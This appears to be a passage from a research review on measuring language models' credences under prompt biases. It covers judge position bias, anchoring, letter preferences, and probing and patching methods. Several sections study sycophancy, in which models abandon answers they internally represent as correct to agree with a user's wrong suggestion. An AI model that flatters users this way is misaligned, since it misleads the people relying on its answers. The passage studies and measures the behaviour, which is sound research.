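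Let q be a judge's preference for one answer over another in log-odds, and let b be its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first answer are q + b when the preferred answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second. If b is 0.5 and q is 0.3, these are 0.8 and 0.2, so the judge favors the first answer in both orders and its choice reverses when the answers are swapped. If q is 2, they are 2.5 and −1.5, and the same answer wins in both orders. A constant b therefore causes reversals only on questions where q is smaller than b. This also fits Ok and colleagues' finding that unstable answers cluster where the two leading options have similar probabilities.

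To test whether the bias depends on closeness, a researcher has to calculate b for each pair, as half the sum of the two log-odds, and compare close pairs with clear ones. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies this calculation to verdicts on a scale from −2 ("B much better") to +2 ("A much better"), and warns that the ends of the scale can distort the results. If q is 2 and b is 1, the two verdicts should be 3 and −1, but the scale stops at 2, so the calculation gives q = 1.5 and b = 0.5. A constant bias therefore appears half as large on a clear comparison.

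The direction of the reversals provides another check, because a judge with a constant offset and little noise should always favour the same position when its choice depends on order. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits one position term to each of three judges of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a term of −2.35 and favoured the second position in 794 of the 795 cases where it clearly chose by position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a term of only −0.11 and favoured the second position in 68 cases and the first in 38. One constant describes Claude Haiku 4.5's reversals well, but DeepSeek's may reflect random error or a bias whose direction depends on the item. Distinguishing these would require repeated verdicts on the same pairs.

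*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-4.1-mini. The first response won most trials on 17 of 29 questions, which is not a significant overall preference, yet 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position bias. If the bias favors the first response on some questions and the second on others, subtracting the average offset would correct almost nothing. These results are evidence of position bias only if each pair appeared equally often in both orders. Otherwise, a better response that usually came first would also win more often than chance.

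A constant term is still useful for prediction. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled the log-odds of choosing the first answer as a judge's sensitivity to quality times the difference in quality, plus a constant for position. Accounting for position reduced log loss on new data by 14% to 23% across four datasets. They did not compare this with a model whose position term varies by question, so the gain shows only that a constant position term predicts better than none.

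Averaging probabilities over the two answer orders understates a judge's preference, and Liu and colleagues' analysis implies that this can make a constant bias appear to vary with the strength of the preference. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, an offset of 2.20 in log-odds. After averaging, a preference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18, about 36% of its real size, while a preference of 3 shrinks to 1.68, or 56%. The bias therefore seems to suppress weak preferences more than strong ones.

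For nearly equal answers, the proportion of a judge's sensitivity that remains is 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equal answers minus the probability of choosing the second. In the example, D is 0.8. Liu and colleagues estimated D for 15 judges from 594 prompts, then compared each judge's sensitivity with and without the position term on another 198. The logarithms of the observed and predicted sensitivity ratios had a correlation of 0.99. This supports the formula across judges, but each judge contributes only one ratio, which averages over any differences between prompts.

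### Suggested answers, question by question

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) measured how a suggestion affects individual questions. They tested 56 open models on questions with one true and one false option. For each question, they calculated the model's margin, ln P(true) − ln P(false), averaged over both orders of the options. The suggestion's push is the drop in this margin when the prompt endorses the false option. An answer flips only if the push exceeds the original margin.

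Flip rates averaged 17% when the user was very unsure of the false answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when an expert endorsed it. These rates depend on both the margin and the push, so De Marez and colleagues report the two separately.

The analysis included only questions on which the model initially preferred the true answer, which could make the push look larger than it is. On some of these questions, the model preferred the true answer only because the neutral wording happened to help, so its margin would tend to fall under any new wording. Controls suggest that this exaggeration is small. When the prompt added a social detail, such as that the user was a professor, but endorsed no answer, under 1% of answers flipped.

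De Marez and colleagues also warn that a more confident model moves further in log-odds under the same pressure. They therefore divide each shift by the standard deviation of that model's neutral margins. After this scaling, a shift of 0.8 in a model whose margins have a standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to a shift of 2.4 in a model whose margins have a standard deviation of 3. The same problem can arise between two subjects within one model if the margins are much more widely spread in one subject than in the other.

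If a bias pushes equally hard on every question, the model should switch its answer on all the questions whose initial margin is smaller than the push, and on no others. Every question on which it switches would then have a smaller margin than every question on which it doesn't. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added cues such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly. Among pairs of one question on which the model switched to the cued answer and one on which it did not, the first had the smaller initial margin only about 69% of the time, averaged over 12 models.

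This is some of the best evidence that the bias varies between questions, though part of the shortfall may come from the measure. The measure compares the correct answer with the next best option, which may not be the one the cue favours. Pooling cues of different strengths would also weaken the sorting.

In an additional analysis, Gupta, Zhang and Jin predicted how far the cue moved the margin on held-out questions. The initial margin had almost no predictive value (correlation 0.08), while a measure of how strongly the network attended to the cued letter reached correlations of 0.84 and 0.85 in two models. The low correlation is hard to interpret because the margin is a difference in probabilities. A constant offset of −2 in log-odds lowers probabilities of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.99 by 0.41, 0.45 and 0.06, and a straight line fits that pattern badly. The attention measure also partly reflects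 the answer the model is about to give, so it may register the size of the shift without being an independent cause of it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin base none of their main claims on this analysis.

The kind of question mattered more clearly when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning, the share of correct answers that Tulu-3-8B, an open model, abandoned for the cued answer fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. The cue's push may have shrunk more on arithmetic, or working out the sum may have made the model so confident in the correct answer that the same push no longer changed it. Flip rates fit both explanations, and margins measured after the reasoning help little because they mostly reflect the answer already reached.

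### What a predictable interaction leaves recoverable

A researcher may still be able to recover a model's credences when the offset varies between questions. Suppose an asker's doubt lowers the log-odds by 1.5 on medical claims and by 0.3 on claims about films. If the researcher estimates both offsets and adds each back to the log-odds for its topic, the scores with and without the doubt agree, and one number per claim describes the model's confidence. The table shows what comparing prompts can recover under different patterns of offsets.

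| How the offset varies | What a researcher can recover |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Differences in log-odds between any two items |
| In proportion to the credence | The order of the items and the relative sizes of the gaps |
| With a known feature, such as topic | Differences within a topic, and differences between topics relative to a chosen prompt |
| Without any pattern | An average over the sampled prompts |

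Comparisons between topics are only relative because the neutral prompt may have its own topic-dependent bias. If it raises every medical claim by 0.7, that amount stays in the estimated credences. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives the corresponding result for judges. If a judge's preference depends on an answer's quality θ and on a feature x, such as length, comparisons reveal only the sum θ + cx, not how much of it comes from quality and how much from a preference for length. Comparisons can reveal a constant preference for the answer shown first, because swapping the answers changes only their order. Separating length from quality in the same way would require lengthening an answer without making it better or worse.

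Estimating an interaction that does not exist can also make results less accurate, and finer categories increase this risk. In a simulation from the same paper, where the judge had no bias, a model that allowed for bias found 79% of the best items, while a model that assumed none found 86%.

If no feature predicts the shifts, the remaining option is to average each question's confidence over several prompts. This helps only to the extent that the question's deviations differ from prompt to prompt.

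## Finding where in the model a bias arises

A prompt can change a model's confidence score in two ways. It may leave the model's internal representation of whether a claim is true unchanged but distort the *readout*, the last steps that turn internal activations into probabilities for answer tokens. Or it may change the representation itself, which the readout then converts accurately. Both can produce the same scores, so researchers have tried to distinguish them by tracing a bias through the network's activations from the prompt to the answer. This requires open models, and most of the results below come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

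### Probes, layer readouts and patching

A network keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *hidden state*. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while feed-forward blocks process each token's state separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final token's state into logits.

A *linear probe* looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe several ways to find one. The simplest subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from that of true statements:

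v = mean(true) − mean(false)

p = 1/(1 + e^(−v·x))

Here x is the hidden state of a new statement, and v·x is its log-odds of being true according to the probe. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and that true statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0). Then v is (2, 0), and a statement at (0.7, 3) has log-odds of 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. The second number has no effect, however large it is.

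A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with truth, but not that the model uses this information to answer. A probe also does not solve the identification problem, because the level of its scores depends on the statements used to build it.

The *logit lens*, also called vocabulary projection, applies the output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. It shows at which layer an answer starts to score higher than the other answers. It misses any information that the network stores in a form the output matrix does not pick up, even if later layers use that information.

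*Activation patching* tests causes. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as a plain question, and saves its hidden states. The researcher then runs it on a second prompt, such as the same question with a suggested answer, but replaces one hidden state with the saved one. If the original answer returns, the replaced state carried the effect of the suggestion. The size of the effect is

(patched − target)/(source − target)

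where each term is a difference between two answers' logits, the source is the plain run and the target is the run with the suggestion. If Fincher leads Tarantino by 3 in the plain run, trails by 1 after the suggestion and leads by 2 after patching, the effect is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

A large patching effect in a late layer is weak evidence about where a bias began. The final token's state after the last layer completely determines the output, so patching it restores the original answer no matter where the difference arose. Patching also doesn't show what a hidden state represents. A state that carries the effect of a suggestion could contain a revised belief or just a record of what the asker wants to hear.

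### How a model selects a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the right option and then produce its letter. A preference for a letter could distort the second step without affecting the first. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates the steps with a copying task. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours. Every model tested named the colour correctly without the list, so errors with the list occur in matching the colour to its letter.

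They then patched hidden states, copying them from one prompt into another where the correct option had a different letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, replacing the final token's state at layer 24 switched the predicted letter, while replacing it at earlier layers did not. Under the logit lens, the predicted letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The model had therefore encoded its choice a few layers before the logit lens clearly showed it.

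When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the hidden states in Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. A network can thus favour the usual letters partway through its computation without this affecting its answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed correct answers from models that handled reordered options well, so their results show only where letter bias could arise. They cite a 2024 study by Li and Gao that examined the bias directly in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that tends to answer "A" when the prompt has no examples. Li and Gao traced this preference to the feed-forward blocks and greatly reduced it by changing a single vector of weights. This suggests that the bias arises in the readout, since a vector that promotes "A" regardless of the option beside it carries no information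 about that option. However, GPT-2 is a poor guide to current models because it cannot reliably match options to letters, which leaves it little besides the letter preference to base its answer on.

### The path of an irrelevant number

The most detailed internal study of anchoring is *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. It used 100 estimation questions, each with nine numerical options that included the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. The prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of X's of the same token length. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions.

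The outcome was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the anchor's option, which equals the log-odds of the correct option against the anchor. Mentioning the anchor lowered this difference in every model. The average drop ranged from 0.12 for low anchors in the original Llama to 7.10 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Qwen. Even with the drop of 7.10, the average estimate rose by only a fifth of the range between the options. This can happen when the correct option starts with a much higher logit than the anchor's option. For example, if the log-odds fall from 12 to 5, the correct option still has over 99% of the two options' combined probability.

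To find the parts of the network responsible, the study used *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component, or each connection between components, contributes to the drop in the difference between the two options. It then tested the rankings by keeping the highest-ranked parts' activations from the control prompt and replacing all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. If the difference is 4 without the anchor and 1 with it, keeping a set of parts that brings it back to 3.7 recovers 90% of the gap.

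The best ranking of connections recovered 92% to 97% of the gap, averaged over selections of different sizes. The comparable ranking of whole components recovered 60% to 71%. Anchoring in these models therefore depends on particular connections in the network and is harder to attribute to a few biased components.

Low and high anchors acted through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and those selected for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The important connections started mostly in the first half of the layers in Llama, but mainly in the middle and late layers in Qwen.

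Huang and colleagues had earlier concluded that anchoring happens in fairly shallow layers. They selected ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was anchored. The anchor came from a higher-or-lower question in six of them and was an unrelated number in the other four. They corrupted the prompt's representation and restored hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the states of the anchor and of the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers.

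This finding agrees with the later result for Llama but not with the one for Qwen. It applies only to the token positions of the anchor text. Once attention heads have carried the number to later tokens, restoring it at its original position has little effect, even if the number still influences the answer through those tokens. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when Llama reads the anchor than of when the anchor distorts the estimate.

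Neither study measures the model's estimate inside the network, so neither can show whether the anchor changes it. In the multiple-choice design, the slot machine's number reappears among the options, so a bias towards repeated numbers would produce the same drop even if the model's estimate did not change.

### How a suggested answer enters

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) used the logit lens to follow Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered exam questions with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the suggested one. The results with and without the suggestion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and the suggested answer dominated from about layer 19.

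Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, which would be easiest to recognise if the model first favoured the correct answer and then dropped it. In their results, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer when the suggestion was present, but the knowledge may still have been there in a form that the logit lens misses.

Their patching experiment does not show where in the model the user's suggestion acts. Replacing activations in one direction reduced agreement with the user, and replacing them in the other direction produced it. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer, and patching there should have a strong effect no matter where the suggestion acted. They chose this layer as the one where the output distributions with and without the suggestion differed most, but elsewhere they report that this difference peaks at around layer 23.

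In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed a better test on the same Llama model. Besides the plain question and the question with a wrong suggestion, they used a third prompt that swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model's letter changes in both altered prompts, but only the one with the suggestion contains an opinion. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under every swap but got wrong after a suggestion.

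They patched the final token's hidden state from the plain run into each altered run, layer by layer. With swapped letters, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, where the effect suddenly became large, so the model starts retrieving its answer at about that layer. With the suggested opinion, the effect began to rise at around layer 12, so information about the opinion had reached the final token about five layers before the model retrieved an answer. The logit lens showed nothing until layer 17 because the opinion was not yet stored as a score for any letter.

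A small group of attention heads before layer 17 carried the opinion. Probes trained on the output of these heads could identify the suggested answer but did poorly at identifying the correct one. Later heads carried the answer the model went on to give. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the agreement with wrong suggestions and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In similar-sized Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

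In one variation, the user described the answer as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user gave the letter. The model must have worked out which option the description meant, so repetition of a word in the prompt cannot explain the effect.

When the user challenged the model's answer without offering another ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten most important heads were the same as for suggestions. Several of the new ones encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. One correction for social pressure may therefore not work for both suggestions and challenges. The separation may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on factual questions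 with agreement on questions that have no correct answer. Their internal representations were more unified in Gemma-3-12B-IT and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The early arrival of the user's opinion does not show that the model's belief changed. The signal may only point to the option the user prefers and steer later retrieval towards it, as Chen and colleagues interpret it. But a model that treated the opinion as evidence would also need a route from the opinion to the answer. Disabling that route would restore the original answer in either case, just as a person who never heard a piece of testimony would keep their original view.

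A better clue is whether the network distinguishes reliable users from unreliable ones. Wang and colleagues found that users who called themselves beginners had nearly the same effect as users who claimed to be professors. In Llama's last layer, the average hidden states were very similar across levels of expertise, but far from those for opinions with no stated level. They conclude that the models do not encode expertise and, if they are right, the shift cannot be a proper response to testimony.

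The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The prompts with a stated level all contain an extra sentence about the user, which alone could group them together. An earlier layer may also have contained information about expertise that is missing from the last layer, and a trained probe might still find a direction that separates beginners from professors even though their averages are similar.

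### Does the model still register the error?

The first hypothesis predicts that when a user pushes a model into a false answer, some part of the network still represents the answer as false. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, claims to have found such a representation in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts in which the user was wrong and prompts in which the user was right. A second ranking compared false and true statements with no user opinion. The two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, depending on the model. In three models, a probe built from the prompts with user opinions also separated true from false statements without them. It ranked a random true-false pair correctly 83% to 85% of the time, compared with 61% in the smallest Qwen model.

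Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). But when Chen and colleagues disabled heads, agreement fell. These results can both be true if the heads disabled in the two experiments have different functions. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing wrong opinions with right ones tends to find heads that respond to truth rather than heads that carry the opinion.

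These results show that the models contain a signal about factual error that helps them resist a mistaken user. They are weaker evidence that the signal persists when a model agrees with the user. The directions are averages over all prompts with a wrong user, and Gemma-2-2B resisted on most of these, so the signal could be strong when the model resists and weak when it agrees. The model would then agree mainly when it was unsure, which is what we would expect if a constant push toward agreement were added to a single graded credence.

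To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to measure the signal for each claim with and without the suggestion, and report separately the claims on which the answer changed. If the signal for "false" is as strong on those claims as on the others, the model gave the suggested answer even though it still represented the claim as false.

The results of disabling heads also need careful interpretation. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on isolated statements was already at the chance level of 50% and stayed there after the heads were disabled, so this test could hardly have shown a loss of knowledge. In models with 70 billion parameters, disabling the shared heads did not have the effect it had in small models, although other interventions on those heads did. Pandey attributes this to other components taking over. A model may have been using a component even if disabling it changes nothing.

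### Truth probes that move with the context

If the second hypothesis is right, a truth probe's score for a claim should change with the surrounding text. Schouten and colleagues tested this in two Llama-2 models and two versions of OLMo, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one dataset, the prompt described a picture the model could not see, for example "Four children are playing in some water." The probe scored a second statement, such as "The children are wet." The researchers removed the first statement, replaced it with an unrelated one or with random characters, or called it incorrect.

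The probes generally responded to relevant statements, but they often responded to text that should have made no difference too, and sometimes their outputs moved in the wrong direction. Schouten and colleagues measure such errors relative to the effect of a relevant premise. Suppose the probe gives "The children are wet" a probability of 0.50 on its own, 0.80 after the sentence about the water and 0.59 after random characters. The relevant sentence adds 0.30 and the random characters add 0.09, so the error is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3.

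Their probability already corrects for one kind of bias. They score each statement twice, once followed by "correct" and once by "incorrect", and combine the two scores:

p = ½ × (1 + p(correct) − p(incorrect))

If the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 0.7. A tendency to score both versions high cancels out, much as comparing a claim with its negation cancels a preference for "Yes". The remaining sensitivity to irrelevant text therefore comes from something else.

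In a further experiment, they shifted the hidden state of the first statement along the probe's direction, and this changed the score of the second statement. The network thus seems to use the direction when it draws inferences, which makes the direction a better candidate for a credence than one that merely correlates with truth. This also makes the direction's response to random characters more troubling, because if the direction does represent the model's credence, irrelevant text changes the credence itself.

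Before drawing this conclusion, a researcher has to check that the probe's direction still separates true statements from false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) studied how context changes that direction and the distance between true and false statements. The directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle ones. Context generally increased the distance between true and false statements, and relevant context usually caused larger changes than random context.

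A rotation of this kind can look like a loss of confidence. If context turns the true–false direction by 60 degrees without changing the distance between true and false statements, a probe built without context measures only half the separation, because cos 60° is 0.5. Log-odds of 2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one become 1 and −1. The probabilities move from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27, although the model distinguishes the statements as well as before. A probe built with context would show no change, so researchers should use both kinds of probe before they attribute a drop to the model's credence.

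The clearest case of a distorted representation comes from logic and involves no misleading prompt feature. Language models, like people, tend to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on syllogisms such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats." Qwen2.5-32B judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions to be valid, but only 61% of the valid arguments with false conclusions.

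One study found a direction in the hidden states that separates valid from invalid arguments, and another that separates true from false conclusions. The cosine between them averaged 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). At a cosine of 0.6, moving a hidden state one unit towards "true" also moves it 0.6 units towards "valid". Adding the truth direction to the hidden states changed the models' verdicts on validity, and models whose two directions were closer had a stronger bias.

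Part of that last relation may come from how Bertolazzi and colleagues built the validity direction, which was from the arguments that the model itself labeled valid and invalid. A biased model is more likely to label an argument valid when its conclusion is true, so its "valid" group contains more true conclusions and the direction partly reflects that difference. The steering results are harder to explain this way because they don't depend on a comparison between models.

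The directions influenced the verdicts only in late layers. A bias in a late layer can still distort what the model represents, so the depth of a bias in the other studies does not by itself show whether it comes from the readout.

### What a stable probe may be tracking

Suppose a probe's score for a claim stays at 0.85 while the model's stated confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.40 under pressure from the user. This could happen because the model kept its credence and misreported it, or because the probe tracks what most people believe, which one user's opinion does not change.

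Levinstein and Herrmann raised the general form of this objection in 2023. As Schouten and colleagues summarise it, probes may pick up any property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as how many people believe a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes still failed on negated statements even when the training data included negations.

The objection is strongest against probes that use no labels. The best-known method, Contrast Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. It minimises the average over all pairs of

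(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the score for the statement and p⁻ the score for its negation. The first term makes the two scores sum to 1, and the second pushes them away from 0.5. A probe that tracks popular opinion would give "Bats are blind" a score of 1 and "Bats are not blind" a score of 0. Both terms are then zero, so the method treats this probe as perfect although the claim is false. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any probe of this kind an arbitrary one exists with the same loss.

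Labels help distinguish truth from popular opinion only if the probe's training set includes statements on which the two differ. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements so that the models would have learned the answers, but truth and popular opinion agree most on such statements.

Defenders of probes can cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that their probes worked across different sets of statements and that shifting hidden states along the probe's direction made models call false statements true. The second result implies that the property the probe detects plays some role in the model's judgements. But a model that answers by predicting what people would say could also call false statements true if the shift changed its estimate of popular opinion.

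The experiment with the unseen picture provides more specific evidence. The public has no opinion on whether the children in a particular picture are wet, so a probe whose score rises after the sentence about the water must be tracking something besides popular belief. It could still be tracking what the text implies, or what its author would say, even if the model believes neither.

Schouten and colleagues reduce that risk by leaving named people out of their data. They accept that they cannot fully separate a model's beliefs from common beliefs, and consider their results useful whoever the beliefs belong to. That is reasonable for research on how models process context, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the credence is the model's own.

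Another response is to measure the competing perspectives separately. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes can decode both what a character in a story believes and what is true in the story. When a user suggests an answer, one probe could similarly decode what the user believes and another what is true. If the suggestion changes only the first probe's output, the model represents the user's opinion without adopting it. The test works best with claims on which truth, popular opinion and the user's view all differ, because probes for any two that agree would make the same predictions.

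### What an early or late distortion implies

To compare the hypotheses for one prompt bias, a researcher needs log-odds from the output and from a probe for the same claims under both prompts. The table shows invented results for a claim the asker doubts, given as changes from the neutral prompt.

| Change in the output | Change in the truth probe | Change in answers that depend on the claim | Reading that fits best |
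|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.0 | None | One credence plus a reporting bias |
| −2.0 | −2.0 | In line with the lower score | A credence that the prompt changes |
| −2.0 | −2.0 | None, or in unrelated directions | No credence |

The third column is necessary because a probe alone cannot show what role a representation plays. If the probe's score for Fincher falls but the model gives the same answer when asked which other films the director of *Fight Club* made, the probe may have tracked only the tone of the prompt.

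Where a researcher applies a probe can determine the result in advance. In these models, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. If the prompt states the claim first and the asker's doubt afterwards, the hidden states at the claim are identical with and without the doubt, so a probe applied there must give the same score. To measure the doubt's effect, the researcher has to apply the probe after the doubt, for example by repeating the claim at the end of the prompt and probing there.

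If a distortion enters after the model has represented whether the claim is true, that favours *one credence plus error*, where the error is a bias in reporting. The letter preference that Li and Gao traced in GPT-2 comes closest to this pattern. If such a distortion is the same for every question, it is the offset d in the measurement model, and a researcher can remove it without changing the credence. A late distortion that varies with the question also leaves the credence intact, but a researcher would have to read the credence from earlier layers.

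If the representation shifts between prompts, the model does not have a single credence that stays fixed across them, provided that the probe tracks credence and the representation has not merely rotated. The prompts may have changed the model's credence, or the model may have none. When the prompt suggests an answer, comparing the probe's scores (not the model's outputs) across askers with different stated reliability could help to tell which. Random numbers and option order are not evidence, so a representation that shifts with them is at best a credence that responds to irrelevant text.

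## How model size and later training change the biases

If a newer model changes its answers less often under pressure, the pressure may shift its confidence less, or the model may have been surer of its answers to begin with. To tell these explanations apart, researchers use the same questions and prompts to compare models that differ in one respect at a time. They test a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, against its tuned version, or they test several sizes from one family.

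### Comparing models fairly

Suppose a suggestion adds 1 to the log-odds of a wrong answer in both a base model and its tuned version. The base model starts at −0.5 and moves to +0.5, so the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and the model's choice changes. The tuned model starts at −3 and moves to −2, so the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12 and the choice stays the same. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that tuning had removed the bias.

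Tuning often pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 in this way, and the log-odds can then be misleading too. If tuning simply multiplied all of the base model's log-odds by 3, the suggestion would move the tuned model from −1.5 to +1.5. The shift would be three times the base model's, but the same answers would change. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divide each shift by the spread of the model's neutral margins.

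Studies of suggested answers usually keep only questions that a model first answers correctly, so a tuned model that gets more of the hard ones right may be tested on a harder set. De Marez and colleagues therefore compare two models only on questions that both answer correctly under the neutral prompt. The prompt format can also differ, because tuned models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, while base models continue plain text. A researcher who changes the format along with the model can't tell which caused a difference, so it helps to test the tuned model in both formats.

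### Following the examples in the prompt

The best-known early result on size comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Wei and colleagues reversed the labels of the examples in a prompt, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", then scored the models' answers against the original labels. A model that ignores the reversal keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows it scores below 50%.

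With 16 examples per label, reversing every label in the prompt lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5% and that of Google's PaLM models to as low as 31%, while small models stayed near or above chance. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, called Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance. Instruction tuning had made them rely more on the usual meaning of the labels. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, so not all instruction tuning has this effect.

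Following reversed labels can be a rational response to the prompt rather than a bias. Suppose a reader classifies 90% of reviews correctly and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the labels have their usual meaning. Each reversed example is nine times as likely if the labels are swapped as if they are not. After four such examples, the odds are 6,561 to 1,000 in favour of a swap, and the prompts contained 32. The larger models therefore responded as a rational reader would, while the Flan-PaLM models, which resisted the reversed labels, failed to learn from the prompt.

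*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) later tested Llama 2 and also found that reversed labels affected larger models more, with a similar or stronger effect in the base versions. Training can restore the tendency to follow reversed labels as well as weaken it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. These models became much better at following reversed labels than instruction-tuned models, although their training contained no reversed labels.

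Sensitivity to example order may change differently. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) found that reordering the examples mattered most in smaller models, and that adding examples did not significantly reduce the variation. In Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave much more weight to recent flips than the base model did. Tuning can therefore make a model less likely to reinterpret labels but more responsive to the latest ones.

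### Letters, positions and irrelevant numbers

Neither size nor tuning reliably removes preferences for option letters. Zheng and colleagues found that models in the same family did not share a favourite letter. In newer tests by Li and colleagues, the accuracy gap for direct answers was wider in Qwen3-235B than in Qwen3-32B. Lin cites a 2025 experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that other researchers had reported for GPT models.

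A strong letter preference can also distort measurements of another bias. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested how often two instruction-tuned models of similar size chose the answer that matched a user's opinion. Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time and Google's Gemma 2 27B 59.7%. Gemma also had a 93% bias towards option A, so the paper used both answer orders for every question. With both orders, a model that always answers "A" agrees with the user half the time. Gemma's lower rate may therefore partly reflect its preference for "A" rather than a weaker tendency to agree with users.

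The trend with size is more favourable for irrelevant numbers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, these numbers anchored far fewer answers in the largest models than in the smallest, though the models also differed in family and training. Part of the trend probably comes from larger models knowing more of the answers, given Owusu and Feldman's finding about unsure models.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

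In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models on biases that psychologists have found in people. One is the *certainty effect*. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But they tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, where both chances are a quarter as large. Another is *belief bias*, confusing believable arguments with valid ones, which Bertolazzi and colleagues also studied.

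The bias score for the certainty effect is how often the model chooses the safer option when that option is certain, minus how often it does so when that option is not certain. The score for belief bias is how much more often the model judges arguments correctly when believability and logic agree than when the arguments are about invented things. The table shows each score before and after tuning. The OLMo figures come from a later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025).

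| Bias | GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct | OLMo, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.00 to −0.13 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.04 to −0.32 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

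In the first three families, tuning raised every score. But a base model can score near zero without reasoning well, because a model that calls every argument valid gets zero on both belief scores. In a related test of choices between products, the base GPT-3 model almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. Such a model can't show a bias about a question's content until it starts responding to that content. The GPT-3 models that judged arguments more accurately also had more belief bias, but GPT-4 was both more accurate and less biased than text-davinci-003.

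Itzhak and colleagues scored base models by the probabilities of candidate answers and tuned models by the answers the models wrote, so the comparison was not perfectly even. The difference in scoring is a small worry, because a correction for base models' standing preference among answers had little effect when they tried it on tuned models.

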